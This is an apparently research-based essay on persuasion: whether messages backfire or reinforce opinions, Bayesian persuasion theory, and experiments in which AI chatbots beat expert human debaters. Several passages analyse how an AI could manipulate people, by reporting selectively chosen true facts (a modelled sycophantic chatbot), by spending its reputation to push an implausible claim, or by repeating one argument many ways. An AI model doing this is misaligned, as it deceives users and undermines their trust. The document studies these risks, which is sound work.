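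Backfire may still happen in some cases. In two studies by Nyhan, Reifler and their colleagues, correcting a false belief about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to get one. That result was replicated, and it concerns what people planned to do, which could matter more than what they believed. But it is an exception among many tests.

### What happens when researchers choose the message

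Guess and Coppock also ran three larger survey experiments of their own on issues where they thought backfire was most likely.

The first experiment took place soon after a mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, and showed 2,122 Americans invented research about the effects of gun control. Most people's views on particular gun policies hardly moved. In the clearest change, evidence against gun control reduced support by about 7 percentage points among people who favoured stricter gun laws.

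In another experiment, about 1,170 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. They stated the minimum wage they wanted in dollars per hour and rated their support for an increase on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares people who saw two videos on the same side with people who saw one from each side, after adjusting for their earlier opinions and characteristics such as age and political party.

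| Prior opinion on raising the minimum wage | Preferred wage after two videos for | Preferred wage after two videos against | Support after two videos for | Support after two videos against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 | +0.77 | −0.13 |
| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 | +0.55 | −0.66 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 | +0.35 | −0.48 |

Every group moved in the direction of the videos on both measures, although the change of −0.13 is too small to distinguish from chance. The videos in favour moved supporters more than opponents when measured in dollars, but moved opponents more on the 7-point scale, where supporters already averaged above 6 and had little room to rise.

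The videos seem to have been about equally powerful whether they opposed people's opinions or agreed with them. Supporters lowered their preferred wage by $1.70 when the videos opposed them and raised it by $1.40 when the videos agreed with them. Opponents raised theirs by $0.60 when the videos opposed them and lowered it by $0.70 when the videos agreed with them. In both groups, the difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error. If opposition and agreement were equally powerful in general, persuasion would reinforce opinions overall whenever people heard their own side more than about half of the time.

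In the death penalty experiment, about 680 people read two studies that supported deterrence, counted against it or were inconclusive. People who read two studies supporting deterrence rated their belief that the death penalty reduces crime about one point higher, out of seven, than people who read two against it. This was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself rose less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and only 0.2 among opponents, many of whom presumably object to it for reasons unrelated to crime rates.

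Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. As Guess and Coppock acknowledge, an average can't rule out that a few individuals moved the other way. If backfire were common, opinions should become more spread out after people receive information, because some people would move toward it and others away from it. Opinions did not spread out in the gun control or death penalty experiments. They did in some of the minimum wage groups, but this would also happen if everyone moved in the same direction by different amounts.

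### Persuasion in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), a draft of a book based on many experiments of this kind, argues that groups with opposed opinions usually respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays roughly the same. A newspaper opinion piece, a video advertisement or a summary of research typically shifts opinions by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

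One of his examples is a 1,000-word article by the Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat tax, in which everyone above a certain income pays the same percentage. In an online sample, reading it raised support on a 1-to-7 scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among people who worked in or around policymaking, the rises were 0.52 for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, though the 0.29 could be due to chance.

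Coppock describes the two parties' responses as similar, but Republicans in the online sample moved twice as far as Democrats. Since Republicans already liked the flat tax more, the gap between the parties grew by more than half a point. John Sides of Vanderbilt University raised this issue in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book among political scientists. Two groups can both move toward a message and still end up further apart, so a message can polarize people without backfiring. Diana Mutz pointed out in the same discussion that even groups that move in parallel never come to agree.

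Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments but not what he calls group cues, which are messages about who supports what. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican voters usually like it more and Democratic voters like it less. In this case, a message in favour of a policy does push some people further against it. Eunji Kim of Columbia University observed that most political messages in the media contain such cues, so experiments that leave them out may describe an unusual situation. But people can only learn once which side the parties are on for each bill. Andrew Little of the University of California, Berkeley suggested that repeating the same cue may add little, while a persuader can keep finding new arguments.

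Over the long term, Democrats and Republicans have moved in the same direction on same-sex marriage but apart on abortion. In an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) shows that support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 demographic groups in the Pew Research Center's published figures, by about 2.1 percentage points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. On abortion, Democrats and Republicans held almost identical views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since diverged. They may have heard different arguments or followed their parties' leaders, or people may have kept their views on abortion and changed parties.

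### Disliking a message and being unmoved by it

Guess and Coppock also found biased assimilation. Their participants, like the Stanford students, rated the study that agreed with them as better and more convincing. But their beliefs moved toward the evidence whether or not they liked it. A person can think that a study is poor and still regard it as a small reason to change their mind, whereas the earlier researchers had assumed that someone who criticises an argument has rejected it.

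Coppock illustrates this with an imaginary Thanksgiving dinner at which a conservative uncle argues for a wall on the Mexican border. If the uncle had stayed at home, his progressive relative would have rated the wall at 2 out of 100, other border security spending at 20, and the uncle at 90. After the argument, the ratings are 1, 25 and 8. The relative is furious and likes the wall even less, because it now seems like something that bigots support. The uncle's points about security have still raised the relative's support for other border spending, although anyone watching the dinner would conclude that he had persuaded nobody.

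Praise for an argument is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind, since people tend to praise arguments they already agree with.

People scrutinise opposing arguments harder, but this doesn't make them hold their original opinions more strongly. Little's explanation, based on his work on mathematical models of motivated reasoning, is that wanting to keep an opinion often weakens the effect of evidence without reversing it. Someone who discounts by 80% a study that contradicts their opinion still moves 20% as far as they otherwise would. In other models, even people who reason consistently can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, but only if they disagree about what it means.

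### Receiving a message and accepting it

In most experiments, participants have to read the message. Outside them, people can turn the page. John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), treats persuasion as having two stages: a person must first receive a message, which means encountering and understanding it, and must then accept it. The chance that it changes their opinion is therefore

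P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given that they received it).

People who follow politics closely receive more political messages, because they read and understand more news. But they accept fewer of the messages that conflict with their values, because they more easily recognise which side a message comes from and can think of more counterarguments. People who ignore politics would be easier to persuade, but messages seldom reach them. The table uses invented numbers to show how people might respond to a message from the opposing party.

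| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it, if they receive it | Change their opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People who pay moderate attention change their opinions most, because they hear enough to be affected but don't know enough to resist. If an experiment made everyone read the message, the least attentive would change most, with 60% changing their opinion compared with 10% of the most attentive. Consistent with this, Coppock's policy professionals moved about half as far as the online sample after reading the same article, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

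Zaller's model can produce reinforcement without any backfire. Suppose the most attentive people also receive 90% of their own party's messages and accept 90% of those. Each message from their own party then has an 81% chance of affecting them, compared with 9% for a message from the other party. Even if both parties sent equal numbers of messages, these people would drift further toward their own. The experiments by Guess and Coppock suggest that the real difference in acceptance is usually much smaller. When they compared people by party, ideology and how extreme or important their opinions were, they found mild differences in effect size but no backfire.

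Researchers disagree about whether the model also predicts backfire. Nyhan and Reifler wrote that it doesn't, because people who reject a message keep their existing opinion. Coppock reads it as allowing backfire, because an unwelcome message can bring counterarguments to mind. In Zaller's account, people answer a survey question by sampling the considerations that come to mind at that moment, so someone who has just been rehearsing objections might give a more hostile answer than usual, possibly without changing their underlying opinion.

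### How little campaigns and advertisements usually achieve

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which American campaigns had contacted randomly chosen voters through letters, phone calls, visits and other means. Their best estimate was that this contact had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in general elections. Campaigns did better in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label. Contact long before election day also had some effect, but that effect had faded by the time people voted.

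Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found slightly more opinion change in 59 experiments on political advertisements, with about 34,000 participants. Most of the advertisements were from the 2016 presidential race. On average, watching one changed a candidate's favourability rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The estimated effect on voting was less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance. The results varied little with who had paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or promoted a candidate, or which party the viewer supported.

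A small effect is not the same as a reinforcing one, although these findings are sometimes taken as support for the reinforcement thesis. If an advertisement raises an opponent's rating of a candidate from 20 to 21 on a scale from 0 to 100, the opponent has still moved away from their prior opinion. An average effect of zero is harder to interpret, because supporters' ratings could have risen while opponents' ratings fell by the same amount. The advertising experiments make that less likely, since viewers from both parties responded in much the same way.

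The results also don't set a limit on how far a better persuader could move people, because another leaflet or 30-second advertisement adds little when voters have heard about both candidates for months. Longer conversations can do more. Canvassers have had some success with deep canvassing, in which they ask voters about their own experiences and listen to the answers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that one openly persuasive conversation with an AI moved both supporters and opponents of a universal basic income away from their prior opinions (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

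## What probability theory says about how far a listener can be moved

The weak record of leaflets and advertisements doesn't set a limit on persuasion. Another way to look for a limit is to work out how far any message could move a listener who reasons perfectly. The usual standard of perfect reasoning is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief after new evidence. Economists and philosophers call someone who follows it a Bayesian. The rule applies directly to beliefs, such as how likely a new drug is to work, and only indirectly to attitudes.

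### One message, three listeners

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A listener who is 60% sure has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. After a message,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the listener's odds that a claim is true before hearing the message, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the message if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. Suppose a company would announce good trial results 80% of the time if its drug worked and 20% of the time if it didn't. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the announcement multiplies every listener's odds that the drug works by four.

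| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 17% | 12 points |
| 60% | 1.5 | 6 | 86% | 26 points |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 97% | 7 points |

All three listeners move in the same direction, as the opposing groups in Coppock's experiments usually did. They also give the announcement the same weight, though their shifts in percentage points are very different.

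The sceptic who started at 5% still thinks the drug probably doesn't work. Her prior odds were 1 to 19, so only a ratio above 19 would take her past 50%. Two independent announcements with a ratio of 4 each multiply to 16, which takes her to 46%, and a third takes her to 77%. The announcements have to be independent, because three articles about the same trial count as one piece of evidence. The rule sets no maximum shift, but a persuader who wants to reverse a confident opinion needs evidence that would be very surprising if the opinion were right.

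### When the same message moves people apart

Listeners can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone suspects that the company boasts mainly to distract investors from its failures. He thinks it would make the announcement 30% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. His ratio is 0.5, so the announcement lowers his belief that the drug works from 20% to 11%. The message backfires even though he reasons correctly from what he thinks of the company.

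A message backfires only if the listener thinks the source is more likely to send it when the claim is false than when it is true. This takes much stronger suspicion than ordinary distrust, which may be one reason experiments so rarely find backfire. A listener who merely thinks the company would praise its drug whatever the results has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the praise doesn't change their opinion.

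Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

They used the same idea to explain the Stanford death penalty experiment, in which both sides reported firmer opinions after reading one study in favour of deterrence and one against. They imagine a supporter, Alice, who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. In their model, 90% of studies reach the right answer if the experts are right, but if the experts are wrong, their bias makes studies equally likely to come out either way.

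Alice now reads two conflicting studies. She believes that if the death penalty works, the experts are probably wrong, so conflicting results are fairly likely (44%). If it doesn't work, she believes the experts are probably right and the studies should mostly agree, so a conflict is less likely (24%). The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.8, which raises her belief that the death penalty works from 80% to 88%. Bob's beliefs are the reverse of hers, so his belief that it works falls from 20% to 12%.

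Jern and colleagues didn't claim that the Stanford students reasoned this way, and experiments that compared opinions before and after seeing the evidence found no such divergence. Jern and colleagues also assigned probabilities at random in three kinds of model where a background belief affects what the evidence means. Two Bayesians diverged in between 5% and 12% of the draws, so rational divergence doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities, but it is not the usual result.

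They also tested whether people behave this way. In an online experiment, 417 participants judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, first from a chart of how common each disease was and then after two contradictory test results. Everyone saw the same chart, but the test results differed between groups, and one group's results made it rational to become more certain. When the researchers reminded participants that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% of this group became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group. Without the reminder, people given the same results as this group most often became less certain.

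In *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, Freeborn (2024) applied this reasoning to whole populations. He simulated 40 people with random starting beliefs about the air pressure and about whether their barometer was right or systematically wrong, then gave them all the same evidence about what the barometer showed. They split into two camps, one that trusted the barometer and accepted its reading and another that rejected both. If the evidence had settled every question, including whether the barometer worked, it should have brought them together.

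A persuader is like the barometer because each message can change what listeners think of both the claim and the source. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor modelled people who mistrust evidence from anyone who disagrees with them. The simulated people split into factions whose members held similar beliefs on unrelated subjects.

*Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia) describes a simple model in which the gap between two listeners' conclusions depends on the gap in their trust in the source. Suppose a claim is 90% likely if the source is reliable and 30% likely if it isn't. Two listeners who put the source's reliability at 80% and 30% will end up 30 points apart on the claim (0.6 × 50). This suggests that a persuader should sometimes work on trust before arguing about the claim.

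They also analysed 3,051 discussions on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to succeed. Replies that challenged the person's assumptions were less likely to, and those that appealed to logic and evidence were slightly less likely. The pattern fits the model, but they acknowledge that it could also reflect politeness or the choice of topic.

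### The prosecutor and the judge

A persuader can also choose what evidence to gather and present. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a persuader can gain from this choice when the listener is a Bayesian who knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the findings honestly. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one.

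The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 300 guilty defendants and 300 of the innocent ones. The judge knows that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. She acquits the other 400, who are certainly innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

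But her average belief is still (0.6 × 50%) + (0.4 × 0%) = 30%. For every Bayesian listener and every investigation, the average of the possible posterior beliefs, weighted by how likely the listener thinks each result is, equals the prior. If some results would raise the belief, others must lower it.

So a persuader can't raise the judge's average belief in guilt, but can get twice as many convictions as revealing the truth would. The same investigation moves her beliefs in both directions. In 600 cases she goes from leaning towards acquittal to just barely convicting, and in the other 400 she becomes certain of the innocence she already leaned towards.

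The average also limits how often a persuader can reverse a confident opinion. If a listener starts at probability *p* and acts only at *t* or above, the chance of getting them to act is at most *p*/*t*. For the judge, this is 30/50, or 60%. For a sceptic who starts at 5%, it is 10% if she needs to reach 50%, and under 6% if she needs to reach 90%. A persuader cannot exceed these limits, however skilled, as long as the listener reasons correctly and knows how the persuader works.

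Lying wouldn't help the persuader either. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication with such a listener can gain the persuader more than the one in their model. If a prosecutor called every defendant guilty, the judge would learn nothing from the claim, because she would hear it about innocent defendants too.

### Whose average stays the same

Before the judge sees the result, she expects her belief that a defendant is guilty to stay at 30% on average. But guilty defendants always produce an incriminating result, which raises her belief to 50%. Among innocent defendants, her belief falls to about 21% on average. Someone who knows the truth can therefore expect evidence to move a mistaken listener away from the listener's prior opinion.

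Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved a more general version in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. When two people start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to move the other's belief closer, on average, to their own initial belief. A prosecutor who was 80% sure of guilt would expect the investigation above to raise the judge's belief from 30% to about 44% on average, while the judge would expect no change on average. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) found conditions under which a persuader gains from almost any difference in starting beliefs, even when the persuader would gain nothing if both sides started with the same beliefs.

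The bound on average belief therefore allows large shifts away from people's opinions. If an AI knew of a thousand popular mistakes and presented good evidence against each, it could move Bayesian listeners a long way, in directions they couldn't have predicted.

Real people can often predict which way their opinions will move. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst imagines Nathan, who has no political opinions but is about to immerse himself in politics. Nathan is 50% sure that abortion is wrong, 50% sure that guns increase safety, and sees no connection between the two. So he is 50% sure that the claims are either both true or both false. But he knows that he will probably become a typical Republican, who believes both, or a typical Democrat, who believes neither. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that he will end up at least 70% sure that the claims are both true or both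 false, his expected future belief is at least 56%. A standard Bayesian's current belief would already equal that expected future belief.

Dorst doesn't conclude that Nathan is irrational, because he thinks a rational person can be unsure what it is rational to believe. But if people can foresee that new friends or a new city will shift their politics, the bound on average belief doesn't hold for them. The same would be true of someone who could foresee that a year of talking to a particular chatbot would make them more conservative.

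### Listeners who misjudge the evidence

The judge knows how the prosecutor chose the evidence. A listener who doesn't know how a speaker chose the evidence can come to believe something false after hearing only true facts.

Suppose 60% of the relevant facts favour a claim if it is true, and 40% if it is false. If a fact picked at random favours the claim, its likelihood ratio is 1.5. Suppose the claim is false, and an AI argues for it in ten messages. For each message, the AI looks through ten new facts and reports one that favours the claim. It will find such a fact 99.4% of the time. The table compares a listener who thinks the AI picked its facts at random with one who knows how it picked them.

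| Belief before | After ten facts, if the listener thinks they were random | After ten facts, if the listener knows how the AI chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 5% |
| 50% | 98% | 51% |

The informed listener hardly moves, because the AI would almost certainly have found favourable facts even if the claim were false. The bound on average belief no longer applies to the trusting listener, and the AI can push that listener's belief in either direction. The more facts it can search, the more reliably it can do this.

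The 60% and 40% come from a model by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated chatbot chose what to report to agree with what the user had just said. Even when it could report only true facts, it made trusting users more likely to become at least 99% sure of something false. Users who suspected the bias, and estimated its strength from the chatbot's behaviour, were misled this way much less often but were still at some risk. Selected truths misled these suspicious users more often than invented facts did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

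Persuaders can also exploit a listener's mistaken beliefs about cause and effect. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) analyses a persuader who wants to convince a listener that one thing doesn't affect another, although it does. A sophisticated listener can't be convinced, but a naive one sometimes can. For example, someone might think that poverty causes an illness when the illness actually causes poverty. The persuader can correctly show that poverty doesn't cause the illness, then falsely claim that some third factor causes both.

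Other listeners know how the persuader chose the evidence but update incorrectly. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study listeners who move only part of the way that Bayes' rule requires. If the judge moved only halfway, an incriminating result that should raise her belief in guilt from 30% to 50% would raise it to only 40%, and she would acquit. She is harder to persuade with one message, but the prosecutor has a reason to send more. Repeating the evidence brings her closer to conviction, and even a result that proves innocence leaves her with some suspicion that the prosecutor can build on. With a perfect Bayesian, the persuader gains nothing by sending a series of messages, because a single message can have the same effect.

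Azrieli and Das show that even an endless series of messages has limited power over a listener whose only error is changing their beliefs too little. They contrast this with work by Levy and colleagues, in which listeners treat related messages as independent and the persuader can produce any belief. An AI that can restate one argument in a hundred ways would be well placed to exploit this mistake.

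In *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), Tadepalli asked whether Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could help people learn safely from AI. The replies focused on the model's assumptions. Eric Neyman thought the bigger challenge was getting an AI to tell the truth at all, which the model assumes. Charlie Steiner pointed out that an AI might get the judge to depart from Bayesian updating.

### Why superhuman skill should make an argument less convincing

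Suppose an ordinary advocate can find a convincing argument for 60% of true claims and 15% of false ones. A convincing argument from this advocate has a likelihood ratio of 4. A superhuman advocate might find one for 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones, which gives a ratio of only 1.1. If a listener knows this, the superhuman advocate's arguments should barely move her, however convincing they feel.

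A weak argument from the superhuman advocate should count heavily against the claim. The advocate fails to find a convincing argument for 1% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and would lower a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to 9%. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma* similarly argues that someone who stops arguing may have run out of evidence, so perfect Bayesians would have a reason to go on arguing forever.

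Listeners shouldn't discount everything a superhuman persuader tells them. A valid proof that they can check themselves is just as good whoever wrote it. Skill is also reassuring in an honest adviser, who would use it to find out what is true. If such an adviser argues for 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones, the ratio is 99, which is enough to raise the sceptic's belief from 5% to 84%.

The listener usually won't know which kind of AI she is talking to. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is the honest adviser and a 10% chance that it is the superhuman advocate, the ratio drops from 99 to 10. Hearing the claim would still raise her confidence in it from 5% to 34%, even if the AI were really the advocate and the claim were false. But because she found the claim so implausible, hearing it would also cut her confidence in the AI's honesty from 90% to 37%. A dishonest AI could therefore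 use its good reputation to shift her beliefs a lot once, but she would trust it much less the next time it made a claim she found hard to believe.

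## What happens when AI argues against a person's view

Probability theory allows an AI to greatly change a mistaken listener's view, but only experiments can show how far real people move when an AI argues with them. In experiments so far, people have on average moved toward the AI's side, and those who began on the other side have tended to move furthest.

### AI against expert human persuaders

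Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 listeners held 18,978 conversations. Three measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations to charity. A typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six exchanges. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

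The researchers tried hard to find people who might beat AI. They began with ordinary online workers. They also held a three-week tournament for 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. Finally, they hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes in their careers.

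All of these people except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so someone half as persuasive as AI would earn £7.50. The debaters chose the ten proposals by voting for the positions they expected to argue best.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift they caused (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
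|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

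AI shifted people's opinions by about 13 points in a quarter of an hour, much more than the skilled humans did. The humans' results were all within three points of each other, despite their very different training. Because AI moved listeners further, a limit on how far people will shift in that time can't explain why the humans did no better.

An average could hide a few very persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect. The most persuasive, a coached debater, shifted opinions by 9.9 points, still four points less than AI. The researchers adjusted each estimate toward the average for that person's group, because a couple of dozen conversations are too few to measure one person's effect precisely. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance could have produced about sixteen.

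Human persuaders were no more persuasive when they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. They reported taking this gentler approach in 71% of their conversations, and AI's lead over those conversations was 6.0 points.

### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

The coached debaters had already lost to AI once. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old conversation. After the coaching, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable factual claims.

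Coaching barely helped the debaters. Their average effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI beat them by 6.0 points in the first experiment and by 4.1 points after the coaching. The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with AI's average over three experiments.

Making AI's replies slower and shorter made much more difference. AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers made some AI systems write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. AI's lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

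So the AI could fit more arguments into a conversation, but it didn't obviously choose better ones than the debaters did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The slowed AI also held longer conversations than the coached debaters (6.4 exchanges compared with 4.7), so it needed somewhat more words to do equally well.

The full-speed AI's lead may therefore depend a lot on how slowly people type. People speak much faster than they type, so the lead might be smaller in spoken conversation. The experiment's rules may also have slowed the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. But most conversations with chatbots take place in text, where AI has this advantage.

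### How far opponents moved

AI's lead over humans was larger among people who began with low agreement (8.7 points at the 25th percentile, against 3.7 at the 75th). People who began with high agreement had less room to move up the scale, which could account almost exactly for the difference.

Suppose people at the 25th percentile start at 30 and people at the 75th start at 70. AI moves everyone a quarter of the way to 100, and a human persuader moves everyone an eighth of the way.

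| Starting rating | Room to move | AI's shift | Human's shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 17.5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 70 | 30 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In this invented example, AI is twice as persuasive as the human with everyone. Its lead is larger among people who disagree, but only because their opinions have further to move. The real participants who disagreed may also have been no easier to persuade than anyone else, relative to how far their opinions could move. But they still changed their opinions, which is what matters for the direction of the shift.

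AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew more (5.4 points), and this difference is harder to explain by the scale. We would expect it from John Zaller's account of public opinion, in which knowledgeable people can think of more counterarguments. But the difference is small, and AI was well ahead in both groups.

AI converted 48% of opponents, while no group of human persuaders converted more than 34%. AI's rate is surprisingly high for an average shift of 13 points. If opponents' ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 50 and everyone moved 13 points, only the 26% who started above 37 would cross the midpoint. With the same spread, AI would have to move everyone 24 points to convert 48%.

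The difference may have arisen because opponents moved much further than the average participant, because many of them started close to 50, or because some moved a very long way while others didn't move. An earlier British experiment, also led by Hackenburg, supports the first explanation. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the experiment's most persuasive AI moved people by an estimated 16 points on average, but by 26 points if they initially disagreed.

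Some people near the middle will also cross it simply because they answer a little differently the second time. This should happen equally often with AI and human persuaders, so AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points in conversions is better evidence of its persuasiveness than the 48% itself.

### Voters talking to an AI that supports the other candidate

Voters may care more about who becomes president than about a policy proposal. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change people's support for presidential candidates and party leaders. In the late summer of 2024, about 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then chatted for about six minutes with an AI that promoted one of them. The researchers chose the AI's candidate at random, so some people heard a case for the candidate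 they opposed and others for the one they supported.

In three accounts, voters who talked to an AI arguing for the candidate they opposed moved toward that candidate. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a scale from 0 to 100, and Harris voters moved 1.5 points toward Trump. The Star's *Studies* (2025), a news agency report, also says that Trump supporters moved almost four points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports the larger shift among Harris voters, at almost four points, compared with 2.3 for Trump voters.

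The shifts were much larger in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, where an AI supporting the other side moved voters by about 10 points.

AI had less effect on voters who already agreed with it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that these voters' support for their candidate grew only slightly, and that the experiments in Canada and Poland found similar effects. Vargiu and Nai also write that the chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at mobilising supporters. This comparison is directly relevant to whether AI changes opinions or reinforces them, because both groups had the same kind of conversation with the same AI about the same candidates.

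Limited room on the scale probably explains part of it, but it can't explain why American opponents moved so little. Someone who rates Harris at 10 out of 100 could move up 90 points, yet the average Trump voter moved less than four. How firmly people hold an opinion seems to matter more here than how much room they have to move.

Because supporters move less, an AI could also disagree with people less often than it agrees with them and still move them away from their opinions overall. If opponents moved 10 points and supporters 2, the AI would have to disagree with people in just over one conversation in six for this to happen.

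American voters had heard about Trump for years, which may be why they moved less than Canadians and Poles. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the shifts were again above 10 points. Kalla and Broockman similarly found that human campaigners had more effect on ballot measures than on general elections. Like human campaigners, AI seems to be less persuasive when voters already know which side they are on, although its effect in the American presidential race was still about four times that of traditional advertisements.

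People can also shift toward the other candidate without changing their vote. Science News reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Lisa Argyle of Purdue University explains there that a conversation can make someone feel warmer toward the opposing candidate without changing their view of their preferred one. A Trump voter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 has moved away from their prior opinion, but will almost certainly still vote for Trump. However, Waldron reports that voting intentions in Canada and Poland did move, by about 10 points.

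### People who argue back

Most of these participants could listen to the AI without arguing back. If they had to defend their opinion against the AI, they might talk themselves into holding it more firmly. Research on classroom debates gives some reason to expect this effect, and teachers often ask students to argue against their own position to avoid it.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 527 American Republicans and Democrats. The researchers told participants they were contributing opinions to help train AI, and asked them to imagine meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played the acquaintance and opened with a provocative remark about an issue such as voting by mail.

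Some participants had to defend their own opinion while the AI argued against it. Others had to argue against their own opinion while the AI defended it. Another 58 people wrote essays alone, either for or against their own opinion.

The people who defended their own opinion against the AI moved toward the AI's side, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations compared with people who defended their opinion in an essay. They also came to think better of people on the other side of the issue. A combative AI that tried to win the debate did no worse than a friendly one that looked for common ground, although the researchers had expected the combative one to make people defensive.

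The devil's advocates moved less, by 0.20 standard deviations. Writing arguments against your own opinion can change your mind, but talking to the AI added nothing to this effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that participants had less reason to reconsider their opinion once an articulate chatbot defended it. If so, the same AI can weaken an opinion by attacking it and help preserve it by agreeing with it. But 17% of the devil's advocates never argued against their own opinion, which would also make the group appear harder to persuade.

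The experiment has other weaknesses. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison between essays and conversations is imprecise. Nobody debated a human, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having any opponent. The change was also narrow, because people's opinions did not move on three other issues they hadn't discussed with the AI.

### Reading an argument instead of discussing it

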